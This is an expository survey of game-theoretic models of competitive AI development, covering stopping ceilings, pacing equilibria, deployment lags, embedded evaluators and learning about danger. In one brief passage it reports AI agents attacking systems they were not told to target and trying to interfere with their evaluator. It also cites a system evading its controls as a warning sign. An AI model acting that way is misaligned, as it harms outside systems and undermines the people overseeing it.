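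Suppose time is measured in years and a firm takes a month, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first expects a payoff of 9.06. A firm whose rival has already stopped, and which keeps racing until it finds out, expects 9.60. The extra 0.54 comes from earning more during the lag. But each month in which both firms race lowers each one's payoff by about 0.6, so neither gains by holding out for long.

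As the lag shrinks, so does the gain from stopping second, while the loss from each day that both sides race stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh use this to bound how far the frontier can overshoot the ceiling. When detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot in every equilibrium is at most roughly a fixed multiple of the average lag, so it approaches zero as the lag does. The result requires that a rival's progress keep hurting profits and that both this harm and the hazard stay bounded.

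The multiple can be large. With the values above, an average lag of one day gives an expected overshoot of at most about 15 days and, at this hazard, an extra chance of disaster of at most about 4 per cent. For an average lag of one week, the limits are about 22 weeks and 34 per cent. The formula gives no limit for average lags above about 20 days, even though Fudenberg and Koh show that in this example every equilibrium ends in finite time with lags of up to 15 years.

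These limits must hold even in the worst equilibrium, so the typical delay may be much shorter. But proving that the race ends does little to show that it is safe if it can continue for months at a hazard that high. Safety may depend heavily on whether rivals learn of a stop within days or within weeks.

### A rival that may never stop

The analysis so far assumes each firm is certain that its rival is rational and knows the stakes. Fudenberg and Koh relax this assumption by supposing that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops. Such a developer might think the danger is imaginary or be unwilling to stop on any terms, so it need not be irrational in the everyday sense. A remark like Bessent's "We can't pause" might lead a rival to suspect that it faces such a developer.

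A rational firm can now try to stop together with its rival on an agreed date, stop first and hope that the rival follows when the news arrives, or keep racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped. The table compares these choices for a firm that thinks there is an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is rational, with the same values of *r*, *h*, *a* and *b* as before.

| Average lag | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever | Equilibria |
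|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 | Stopping together, or racing forever |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Only racing forever |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | One firm may stop first; certain endless racing is ruled out |

With an average lag of 3, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop on the agreed date will stop too, because waiting for proof that the rival had stopped would keep it racing for too long. When the lag falls to 1, proof would come soon enough to make waiting the better choice. But a rational rival would also wait, and stopping first isn't yet worthwhile, so neither stops. When the lag falls to 0.5, a rational rival would follow a stop quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

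If inspections cut the lag from 3 to 1, they would therefore remove the only equilibrium in which rational firms stop. Cutting the lag further, to 0.5, would make stopping possible again.

Fudenberg and Koh divide firms' beliefs about whether a rival is rational into three zones. In the low zone, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, and claim 2 is true. In the intermediate zone, rational firms may stop together or race forever. In the high zone, two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability is at most 1/*k*² when the odds that a rival is rational are *k* times the level at which stopping first becomes worthwhile.

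The square arises because two firms have to hold out. If one rational firm is very likely to wait for its rival to stop, the rival can count on it to follow and does better to stop first, so they can't both be very likely to wait. This guarantee is weak near the edge of the zone. In the table's last row, two rational firms could race forever with a probability of up to 90 per cent. If each firm thought its rival had an even chance of being rational, the limit would be below 1 per cent.

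### How much the paradox matters

In this example, faster detection can eliminate all stopping only if each firm believes the chance that its rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 per cent. A firm with that belief is almost sure that its rival will never stop. If the belief is accurate, both firms are rational in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. In the rest, at least one firm keeps racing whatever the inspection rules, so the stopping that faster detection eliminates would rarely have prevented a disaster.

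The range is so low because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing, which makes even a small chance of reciprocation valuable. If the hazard is instead 0.55, barely above the growth of profits, and the discount rate is 0.3, a joint stop is worth only twice as much as racing, and the range rises to between 73 and 82 per cent. Two rational firms would then be a common case, and a moderate improvement in detection could do real harm.

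The paradox also matters more if the firms' beliefs are wrong. Two developers that are both willing to stop could race to disaster only because each thinks the other is a fanatic. Faster detection can't fully solve this. Even with no lag, a firm in the original example will stop first only if it believes the chance that its rival is rational is above about 5 per cent.

### A hazard that firms know

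Both firms know exactly how the hazard depends on the frontier. They needn't know when disaster will strike, since it could be triggered by a hidden threshold that the frontier may cross at any time. But they agree on the odds, and nothing they discover changes those odds.

A safer technology can lead to a more dangerous outcome even when firms know the hazard. In the score contest, firms advance until the hazard reaches 0.8, however dangerous the technology was at the start. A safety advance that halved the hazard at every level would raise the ceiling from 3.47 to 5.20 and the total chance of disaster from 78 to 83 per cent. Firms that chose together would also go further, and their risk would rise from 22 to 39 per cent. They would accept the extra risk for higher profits, which are all they care about in this model.

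The firms are also identical. If one thought the hazard was half as large as its rival did, it would be willing to continue alone long after the rival wanted to stop, and it would look to the rival much like the type that never stops.

### Danger that depends on both firms, or outlasts the race

When one firm stops at the ceiling, the other stops too, because the hazard doesn't fall when only one firm stops. If each active firm added to the hazard, one firm's stop would make it safer for the other to continue. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this could lead the remaining firm to race for longer. If the hazard in the score contest halved when one firm stopped at 3.47, the other would continue to about 4.40 instead of stopping at once.

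They also consider a danger that persists after development stops, as it might if the technology itself were dangerous to have. Stopping then ends the growth of profits but leaves the firm exposed to the hazard already reached. A firm level with a frozen rival stops only when the growth of its profits is no greater than

(rate at which the hazard is rising)/(discount rate + hazard).

A severe hazard that has stopped rising therefore can't end the race. Adding a constant to the hazard throughout makes firms race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect.

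This change removes the ceiling in the score contest, where the hazard rises by 40 per cent per unit of time. The expression above can therefore never exceed 0.4, while a firm that is level with its rival gains 0.8 by advancing. The firms would still do best to stop together at 1.01. The result that perfect observation rules out endless racing thus depends heavily on where the danger comes from. It applies best to a disaster that happens while developers are building a more capable system, such as a loss of control during training, and is much less reassuring about systems that remain dangerous for as long as anyone runs them.

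### Stops that last

Stopping at the ceiling is persuasive because it is permanent, so a firm that sees its rival stop knows it will never have to catch up again. Permanence also makes an earlier agreement impossible, because a firm that has stopped can't threaten to start again. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling would no longer apply if firms could resume development. Threats to restart might keep a race going beyond it, or might hold both firms at a safer level below it, a possibility they take up in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

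## Slowing down when either side can speed up again

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A firm can try slowing down instead of stopping for good, and go back to full speed if its rival takes advantage.

They start from the September essay in which Amodei calls for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

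### A moving safety threshold

A firm that races, at speed 1, adds one unit of capability per unit of time, while a firm that pauses, at speed 0, keeps the capability it has. The safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1. If *g* is ½, a racing firm's capability grows twice as fast as the safety threshold.

Disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. During that time, the hazard may be constant or may grow with the distance from the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the hazard until safety catches up.

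Racing makes a firm's profits grow at a rate α, and a racing rival makes them shrink at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both advance at speed *g*, each firm's profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but the firms run no risk as long as they stay on or below the threshold.

### Why a leader might wait

Under the racing strategy, a firm goes at full speed in every situation. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are.

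| Position | What the firms do under the pacing strategy |
|---|---|
| Level, below the threshold | Both race up to it |
| Level, on the threshold | Both advance at speed *g* |
| Level, a little above the threshold | Both pause until safety catches up |
| Level, far above the threshold | Both race forever |
| One firm ahead | The follower races, and the leader does whatever pays best against a racing follower |

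The follower has no reason to hold back, because only the frontier creates danger. The leader has to choose between keeping its lead and avoiding the danger. If it waits, the follower's progress reduces its profits, but once the two are level they can advance safely together. Waiting is worthwhile if the lead is small, but if the lead is large, the follower would take too long to catch up, and the leader may prefer to race forever.

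Under the pacing strategy, firms that are nearly level find it easier to slow down than firms that are far apart. This goes against the part of claim 4 that says closer contests make matters worse.

### Three ranges of danger

Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of a race in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate at which a race starting at the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. Two cutoffs determine which strategies are Markov perfect equilibria.

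| Effective hazard | Racing strategy | Pacing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| Between the cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

Each cutoff is the growth in profits that a firm gives up by slowing from full speed to *g*. If both firms slow down, each gives up (1 − *g*)(α − β). If a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. When the danger falls between the cutoffs, the firms want to slow down together, but a leader wouldn't want to slow down alone.

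In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate *r* is 3 and *g* is ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms that start level on the threshold have these values per unit of current profit:

- 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400 if both pace
- 1/(*r* − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9 = 0.345 if both race

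### One slowdown against two kinds of rival

Suppose the leader is on the threshold at a capability of 0.20 and the follower is at 0.10. The leader's profits are about 35 per cent higher than the follower's. If the leader slows to speed *g*, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. During that time, nobody faces any danger and the leader earns profits worth 0.150 per unit of its initial profit.

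The total value of slowing down depends on what the follower does next. If the follower paces, the safe future adds 0.220, and the leader gets 0.370. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again too, so the future adds only 0.189, and the leader gets 0.3396. A leader that never slows down gets 0.3448, so it should slow down if the follower will pace but not if the follower will always race.

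Both outcomes are equilibria, so claim 2 is false in this example. Claim 1 is false too, because racing is not the best reply to a rival that paces. Claim 3 is true of the racing equilibrium, since both firms would be better off if both paced.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about claim 2. It treats universal acceleration as the only Nash equilibrium, although everyone would prefer coordinated restraint, and argues that fear of falling behind intensifies the race. The firms in this example also prefer restraint and lose profits when a rival gets ahead, but they can still pace because each can see a rival break away and respond. Anyone who argues that racing is the only equilibrium therefore has to explain not only the fear of falling behind, but also why developers couldn't respond to each other or why they would find the danger tolerable.

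### Faster safety work and more patient firms

Faster safety work favours pacing because firms give up less by waiting for it. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other values stay the same, racing is an equilibrium but pacing is not when *g* is below 0.1. Both are equilibria when *g* is between 0.1 and 0.55, and only pacing is when *g* is higher.

The effect is weaker if the hazard grows with the firms' distance ahead of safety. When safety moves almost as fast as the firms can, racing firms get only slightly ahead of it, so the race is not very dangerous. With the same α, β and *r*, racing remains an equilibrium for every *g* below 1 if the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance.

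Patience also helps when the hazard grows with distance, because the worst dangers of a race come later. If the discount rate in the leader-follower example were 2 instead of 3, the effective hazard would be about 1.12 instead of 0.9, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

### When firms can punish a breach

Fudenberg and Koh also study subgame-perfect equilibria in which a firm can respond to what its rival did in the past.

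If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level on the threshold will race in every such equilibrium. Each can secure the payoff from joint racing by racing, and no other outcome gives the two firms as much in total. Claim 2 is therefore true, but claim 3 is false because racing also maximizes the firms' joint profits. The public may still need protection from both firms.

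The condition on discounting is strong. With α at 2 and β at 1, the sum of the discount rate and the effective hazard must exceed 5, and a discount rate of 3 is too low for that. More patient firms may do better by taking turns racing, because a firm's profits grow fastest when it advances and its rival stands still.

Fudenberg and Koh show that taking turns can give both firms a higher payoff than pacing at some constant hazards between the cutoffs, if the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than α. Each firm keeps to its turn because breaking the arrangement would start an endless race. But the firm that goes first takes the frontier above the threshold, so turn-taking is more dangerous than pacing and may expose everyone else to a disaster even when both firms benefit.

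The same threat can support pacing. Suppose both firms pace until either departs from the plan, after which both race forever, a strategy economists call a grim trigger. If each firm sees a departure at once, a firm that breaks away gains no head start, and its payoff falls from 0.400 to 0.345. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing. The result holds for many profit formulas, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α. At higher hazards the threat might not be credible, because a firm in the lead could do better by slowing down than by racing.

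With the original profit formula, this condition is the same as the lower cutoff. Punishment therefore supports permanent pacing only at hazards where the Markov strategy already does. Under that strategy, when one firm gets slightly ahead, its rival races to catch up, and the leader does best to wait. Claim 5 is false in either case, because the agreement holds without outside enforcement.

Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the risk firms run in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, if *r* exceeds α and *g* exceeds ½. A firm can pause and let its rival take the lead. The rival then controls the frontier and has its own reason to let safety catch up, since a disaster would end its profits too.

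This protection is weak unless the danger is extreme. With α, β and *r* as before and *g* at 0.9, pausing guarantees a firm more than racing does only if the constant hazard is above about 14. The racing strategy stops being a Markov perfect equilibrium at a hazard of 0.2. Between those values, the guarantee doesn't rule out an endless race supported by strategies that depend on the past.

### Hidden progress makes cheating pay

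AI companies usually have more capable systems in-house than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a deployment lag, *L*. A new system stays hidden for that long, then becomes public, starts to earn money and adds to the danger.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. By the time its rival finds out, the cheater is ahead by (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can match its speed from then on but can't close the gap. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth

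0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4*L*).

With no lag this is 0.345, the value of joint racing. It rises with the lag and reaches 0.400, the value of pacing, when *L* is about 0.61. Pacing is an equilibrium only up to that lag. The time units are illustrative and don't correspond to months, but at a lag of 0.61 the cheater's lead permanently raises its profits about 36 per cent above what they would be if both firms had started racing at the same time.

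| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

If the hazard is 1 or more, a firm doesn't want to race even if its rival never responds. If it is below 0.5, the firms prefer racing anyway. Earlier disclosure can make pacing possible only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. A shorter lag always helps in that range. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* differs in that faster detection could at first make restraint harder.

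Joint racing is a Nash equilibrium for every lag and hazard. If the firms are level and one slows down alone, its rival sets the frontier, so the slower firm loses profits without reducing the danger.

### Which equilibrium the firms would reach

As in a stag hunt, a firm's best choice between the cutoffs depends on what it expects its rival to do. The leader in the earlier example gets 0.3448 by racing. If it slows down, it gets 0.370 if the follower responds by pacing and 0.3396 if the follower keeps racing. It should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 17 per cent chance that the follower will pace. A failed attempt lowers its payoff by only about 1.5 per cent, because it sees the follower's choice at once and can go back to racing.

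Trying to slow down is much riskier when progress is hidden. Suppose two firms are level, and each either races from the start or paces until it sees the other break away. At a constant hazard of 0.9, each gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. The table shows the other payoffs and how confident a firm must be that its rival will pace to be willing to pace itself.

| Lag | Racing against a firm that paces | Pacing against a firm that races | Confidence needed |
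|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.353 | 0.329 | 25% |
| 0.20 | 0.372 | 0.297 | 63% |
| 0.40 | 0.389 | 0.275 | 87% |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.265 | 100% |

At a lag of 0.20, for instance, a firm that paces gains 0.028 if its rival also paces but loses 0.048 if the rival races. So pacing can require a great deal of trust even at lags well below the maximum of 0.61.

Game theorists call an action risk-dominant if it is the better choice against a rival equally likely to take either action. Pacing is risk-dominant only at lags below about 0.13. Risk dominance is one possible guide to what people will do, and Fudenberg and Koh don't use it, but it suggests that the existence of a pacing equilibrium is weak evidence that firms will pace.

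Public statements might help firms settle on pacing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI head Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call. But when progress is hidden, a firm that intends to race is better off if its rival paces, so a firm would say it intended to pace whether or not that was true.

### What embedded evaluators would have to reveal

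Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before they release a system. They suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, could do this by tracking a company's internal research. Amodei also sees evaluators as an aid to coordination, saying in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that voluntary standard-setting will "go better with the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators".

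Amodei's evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether its systems are aligned. But a company could follow every safety practice it has announced and still be racing, so the deployment lag shortens only if rivals also learn how capable its unreleased systems are.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

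Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A company's progress on unreleased systems may well be one of those secrets, but a rival would need to know about it. An evaluator could perhaps report only whether a company has stayed within an agreed limit, without saying how its systems work.

The evaluator's delay also adds to the lag. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. These reviews were about risk and weren't meant to alert rivals to a breach, but a warning that took as long might come too late to deter one.

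Transparency by one company isn't enough either. It lets rivals respond quickly if that company cheats, so the company is less tempted to cheat, but it learns nothing about what its rivals are hiding. Altman said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. According to Outlook India, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, withholding a system for longer increases the lag and makes pacing harder, unless someone tells the other firms what has been withheld.

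### Does hidden capability create danger?

In the deployment-lag model, a system becomes dangerous only when its developer releases it. This assumption fits misuse by customers better than loss of control inside a company. Outlook India reports that OpenAI agents attacked systems they hadn't been told to target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, which suggests that a system can do harm before its release.

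The assumption makes cheating more attractive. Suppose instead that both firms keep their internal systems at the threshold, and that the hazard of 0.9 begins as soon as a hidden system passes it. A cheater would then face the danger for the whole lag before earning anything extra. In the numerical example, secretly starting to race would be worth at most 0.345, however long the lag, compared with 0.400 for pacing. Hidden progress would still be dangerous, but a firm that understood the danger would have less reason to attempt it.

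### Safety progress that nobody chooses

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. In Gan's model, safety knowledge depends partly on the share of computing power a laboratory devotes to it. Gan assumes that quadrupling this share makes learning one and a half times as fast.

If firms could speed up the threshold enough to raise *g* from 0.5 to 0.75, they would eliminate the racing equilibrium in the example with a constant hazard of 0.9. But a higher threshold protects both firms, so each would be tempted to leave the expense to the other. The model can't show how serious this free-riding would be.

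Pausing might also slow safety work if researchers need more capable systems to make progress. Amodei disputes this, at least for a delay of a year or two. The Indian Express quotes him as calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well. If he is wrong, firms would have to wait longer for safety to catch up and would benefit less from pacing.

### More firms, and strategies with more than one outcome

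The model has only two firms, which share the same profit formula. Suppose a third firm harmed each rival's profits as much as the second does. With α at 2 and β at 1, the profits of three firms racing together would not grow, because the progress of each firm's two rivals would cancel out its own. Pacing together would then be better for them at any positive hazard. But a leader that slowed down alone would still give up (1 − *g*)α, as it does against one rival. By this reasoning, adding firms would give each firm more reason to want an agreement, but no more reason to slow down alone.

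A more technical difficulty arises when the firms reach the threshold. Suppose each firm races unless it is exactly on the threshold, where it slows to speed *g*. When both arrive, they could stay on the threshold or pass straight through it. Both paths are consistent with the strategies, because slowing down for a single instant has no effect on capability. Fudenberg and Koh deal with this by crediting each firm with the best path its strategies allow and requiring that one path be best for both.

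Fudenberg and Koh apply the same rule to a firm that deviates, so the rule doesn't simply favour pacing, but it does hide a difference between the two ways of supporting restraint. Firms that go slightly above the threshold pause and return to it under the Markov pacing strategy, but would start a permanent race under a grim trigger. Real companies can't control their progress exactly, so they would need an agreement that allowed for small errors, which Fudenberg and Koh don't model.

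### Starting above the threshold

The pacing strategy doesn't lead to safety from every starting point. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other pause only if they are no more than about 0.06 above the threshold. Safety then takes about 0.12 units of time to catch up, and the chance of disaster during the wait is about 11 per cent. If the firms are further above the threshold, they prefer to race forever, even though the race eventually ends in disaster.

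When firms above the threshold do hold back, they stop completely until safety catches up. Slowing down without stopping doesn't help them, because the gains and losses from advancing both change in proportion to speed. According to The Indian Express, Amodei doesn't intend pacing to halt model training or technical progress. His proposal fits the model best if capabilities have not yet passed the threshold and firms only need to match the pace of safety work.

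The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always know how far they are from the threshold and how dangerous passing it would be. Real developers may disagree about both, and a developer that believes it is still below the threshold will see no reason to slow down.

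## Learning about the danger and about a rival's progress

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms know from the start how dangerous each level of capability is. Real developers learn this as they go, from tests, accidents and near misses, and they also learn how far their rivals have come. News about the danger and news about a rival can have opposite effects on what developers do. The effect also depends on whether all developers receive the news (public learning) or only one does.

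### Two quiet years

Suppose labs A and B both initially think there is an even chance that their technology is dangerous. If it is, each lab's work produces warnings, such as a system that evades its controls, at a rate of one a year. If it is safe, there are no warnings.

A single warning settles the question. Silence is weaker evidence, because a dangerous technology has a probability of e^(−*t*) of staying quiet for *t* years. By Bayes's rule, a lab that has seen no warning for *t* years should put the chance of danger at

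0.5e^(−*t*)/(0.5e^(−*t*) + 0.5) = 1/(1 + e^*t*),

which is 27 per cent after one year and 12 per cent after two. A lab that tests half as thoroughly, and so catches only half the warnings, should still be at 27 per cent after two quiet years. A developer that cuts testing to save time therefore has less reason to be reassured when nothing goes wrong.

If the labs share every warning, they always hold the same beliefs about the danger. After two years without a warning at either lab, each has four years of evidence and puts the probability of danger at 1.8 per cent. After a warning at either lab, both are certain of the danger.

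If each lab keeps its warnings to itself, the labs' beliefs about the danger can come to differ widely. Suppose the technology really is dangerous. After six months, there is a 48 per cent chance that exactly one lab has had a warning. That lab is certain of the danger, while the other has become less worried and puts the probability of danger at 38 per cent. After two years, the chance that only one lab knows is still 23 per cent.

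### What a private warning does to a joint stop

Suppose two labs review their plans after two years, and each wants to continue as long as it puts the chance of danger below 60 per cent. If warnings are public, the labs either both want to stop or both want to continue, so a lab that stops can count on the other to stop too, as in the argument for a ceiling in *Racing to Ruin*.

Suppose warnings are private and only A has had one. B still puts the danger at 12 per cent. If labs stop only after a warning, then if A stops, B will conclude that the technology is dangerous and stop as well. But A might have stopped because it ran out of money or lost a lawsuit. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a lab would have stopped by then for an unrelated reason, A's stop raises B's estimate to 70 per cent, and B stops. If the chance is 10 per cent, B's estimate rises only to 54 per cent, and B continues.

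If A expects B to continue, A may continue too, because by stopping it would lose customers without ending the danger. Both labs would then be racing even though one is certain the technology is dangerous. This can happen even if both have had warnings, because neither knows about the other's. A lab that gets a warning within the first six months would see only a 39 per cent chance that its rival has also had one in that time.

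Moscarini and Squintani (2010) study a similar inference in a race for an invention. Each of two firms has private information about how promising the research is, and sees only whether its rival is still in the race. When one firm quits, the other learns that its rival had discouraging information, and may realize that it has stayed too long itself. This "survivor's curse", as Moscarini and Squintani call it, can make the two firms quit almost together even if their costs and rewards differ considerably. In their model, firms learn that the invention may not be worth pursuing, but rivals could infer danger from a visible stop in the same way if they had few other explanations for it.

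A could tell B about the warning, but if A is still working, B has reason to doubt it, because A would gain if B stopped. Stopping is more convincing because A slows its own progress by doing so. If an outside evaluator reported incidents at both labs, neither would have to guess.

### When public results make everyone wait

If everyone can see the results of an experiment, each developer may prefer to let someone else run it. Economists study this problem as strategic experimentation. In the model by Bolton and Harris (1999), several players divide their time between a familiar option and a risky one whose average return nobody knows, and every player sees all the results. A player that tries the risky option bears any loss alone but shares what it learns, so the players experiment less than would be best for the group.

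Bolton and Harris also identify an opposite effect. A player may experiment in the hope that good results will encourage others to try the risky option, which would give the player more results to learn from.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) solve a simpler version, in which the risky option either pays off at random times or never pays, so one success proves that it is good. Suppose the familiar option pays 1 a year, and the risky option, if good, pays 2 once a year on average. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, learning that the risky option is good is worth 10 to each player, because it raises income by 1 a year forever. A lone player that puts the chance of a good option at *p* gives up 1 a year by experimenting. It gains 2*p* in direct income and 10*p* from the chance of a discovery, so it stops when 12*p* falls to 1, at *p* = 8.3 per cent. Two players acting as one would count the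 value of a discovery to both, so they would stop when 22*p* falls to 1, at *p* = 4.5 per cent.

Starting from an even chance, a lone player gives up after 2.4 years without success, when the chance has fallen to 8.3 per cent. Two players acting together would experiment for a combined 3.0 years before giving up, but two players acting separately also stop at 8.3 per cent, after a combined 2.4 years. They also take longer to reach that point, because each slows down in the hope that the other will do the work.

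Claim 1 is false in this model because a player may do best to hold back while its rival experiments. But this result depends on the assumptions that there is no prize for being first and that a failed experiment hurts only the player that ran it. These assumptions may not hold for AI.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to try

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds an advantage for the firm that moves first. Two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or wait one period. A firm with the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe product, while an unsafe one causes an accident that costs the firm *L* in liability. A release shows everyone whether the product is safe, and its maker can withdraw an unsafe one. A firm that waits runs a private test, which catches an unsafe product with probability β and never raises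 a false alarm. If one firm releases a safe product first and the other follows, the first keeps a share *k* > ½ of the market.

Suppose the two products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The table gives each firm's expected payoff, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas with *L* equal to 1, *k* equal to 0.75 and both periods weighted equally.

| | Risk 57%, test catches 90% | Risk 62%, test catches 75% |
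|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.161 | 0.054 |
| Release alone | 0.183 | 0.045 |
| Wait while the rival releases | 0.108 | 0.095 |
| Both release | 0.145 | 0.070 |

The first case is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms release now although both would be better off waiting for their test results. In the second case, the test is less reliable, so the firms would do better if at least one of them released its product and found out whether it is dangerous. But each prefers to wait, either to learn from its rival's release or to avoid the risk of going first.

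If the products are alike and the periods count equally, the formulas imply that firms may release too early only if 2*k*β² is greater than 1, and may wait too long only if it is less than 1. When *k* is 0.75, the threshold is a test that catches about 82 per cent of unsafe products. A good test makes waiting more valuable to the firms together, but it doesn't remove the reward for going first. The test's reliability, β, is squared because the tests are private, so both have to catch the flaw to keep an unsafe product off the market.

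Even on the wrong side of the line, firms make the wrong choice only at certain levels of risk. With the better test, both release too early if the risk is between 55 and 58 per cent, which Choi and colleagues attribute to "fear of missing out". Between 58 and 60 per cent, they may both release or both wait, depending on what each expects the other to do. These risks are high because the liability is only 1. If it were 9, firms would release too early at risks between about 12 and 14 per cent.

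When the products can differ in safety, a rival's release is less informative. Choi and colleagues find that premature release becomes more likely as the advantage of going first grows and as the products become more alike. Similarity has this effect because being first matters most if both products turn out to be safe and have to share the market, which is more likely when they are alike. The effect holds even though similar products make it easier to learn from a rival.

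Choi and colleagues assume that firms keep their test results private. If the firms in the table shared them, each would release in the second period only if both tests were clean. In the first case, the payoff when both wait would rise from 0.161 to 0.212, which is more than the 0.183 from releasing alone. The game would become a stag hunt, in which both firms could wait without an enforced agreement. In the second case, the same payoff would rise from 0.054 to 0.171, and the firms would do better together by waiting. Public learning about the danger would therefore solve both problems in this example, as long as the firms reported their results honestly. But a firm with a clean test would gain by claiming its product had failed, because a rival that believed the claim would stay out of the market.

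In this model, a firm that waits loses nothing when its rival's product causes an accident. That is realistic for a faulty product the maker can withdraw, but not for a disaster that would ruin both firms. If one release could cause such a disaster, letting a rival go first would be a poor way to learn about the danger. The public may also bear much more of the harm than the firms do. Choi and colleagues show that the right level of liability can make a single firm's timing match the public interest, but two competing firms could still release too early because each wants to be first.

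### Waiting to learn how to make it safe

A developer may already know that a technology is dangerous and wait until it learns how to make it safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states in this position. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, which both can see, and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. At the first two levels, it can deploy the most powerful version it can build. At the second, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third, it can deploy the technology without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster gives each state −1.

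Waiting is difficult for two states at the second level. If both wait for the third level, each has an even chance of losing and an expected payoff of −*e*/2. Suppose one deploys the weaker version once. Let *w* be the probability that this ends the race, through victory or disaster, and *d* the probability of disaster. Deploying improves the state's expected payoff by *we*/2 − *d*. If *e* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.5, the state gains by deploying whenever the risk of disaster is below 15 per cent, even though waiting would eventually make the technology perfectly safe.

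A state that is behind may take a larger risk because it barely understands even its weaker technology. If enmity is high and that technology has a reasonable chance of winning, the laggard deploys it at once, and the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. If enmity is moderate or the technology is too weak, the laggard deploys only after catching up, so a close race is more dangerous. Claim 4, that closer contests make matters worse, is therefore true only in some cases. Stafford and colleagues derive these results from the safest equilibrium for each set of parameter values, and real states might not reach it.

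Better safety knowledge can also lead states to take more risks. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait. If the laggard then catches up, they use only the safer version. If research lowers the risk to below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version they can build at every stage. The race is then more likely to end in disaster, even though the technology is safer.

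Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to hold back small safety improvements until they can reduce the risk substantially. This advice is hard to follow because researchers would have to know how close states are to changing their behavior. It also applies mainly to technologies that states are still reluctant to use. If states are already deploying the most powerful version, any improvement in its safety reduces the total risk.

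### When it helps to know how far a rival has come

A developer with a new advance can release it now or keep improving it and risk being overtaken. It would have to hurry if it saw that its rival had the same advance, but could take its time if the rival had nothing comparable. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) study firms that can't see each other's progress, which occurs at random. The longer a firm waits, the more likely it is that its rival has something too. They find that secrecy delays the disclosure of innovations. If hasty release is what makes AI dangerous, hiding progress from rivals could therefore reduce the danger.

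Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask the same question about safety. They extend the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which secrecy about capabilities is often safer than openness. As before, a state's score is its capability minus its safety level. But now the state with the higher score isn't certain to win, because luck also matters. If one state's score is ahead by *g*, its chance of winning is

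1/(1 + e^(−*mg*)),

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, the state ahead wins 60 per cent of the time if *m* is 2, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20.

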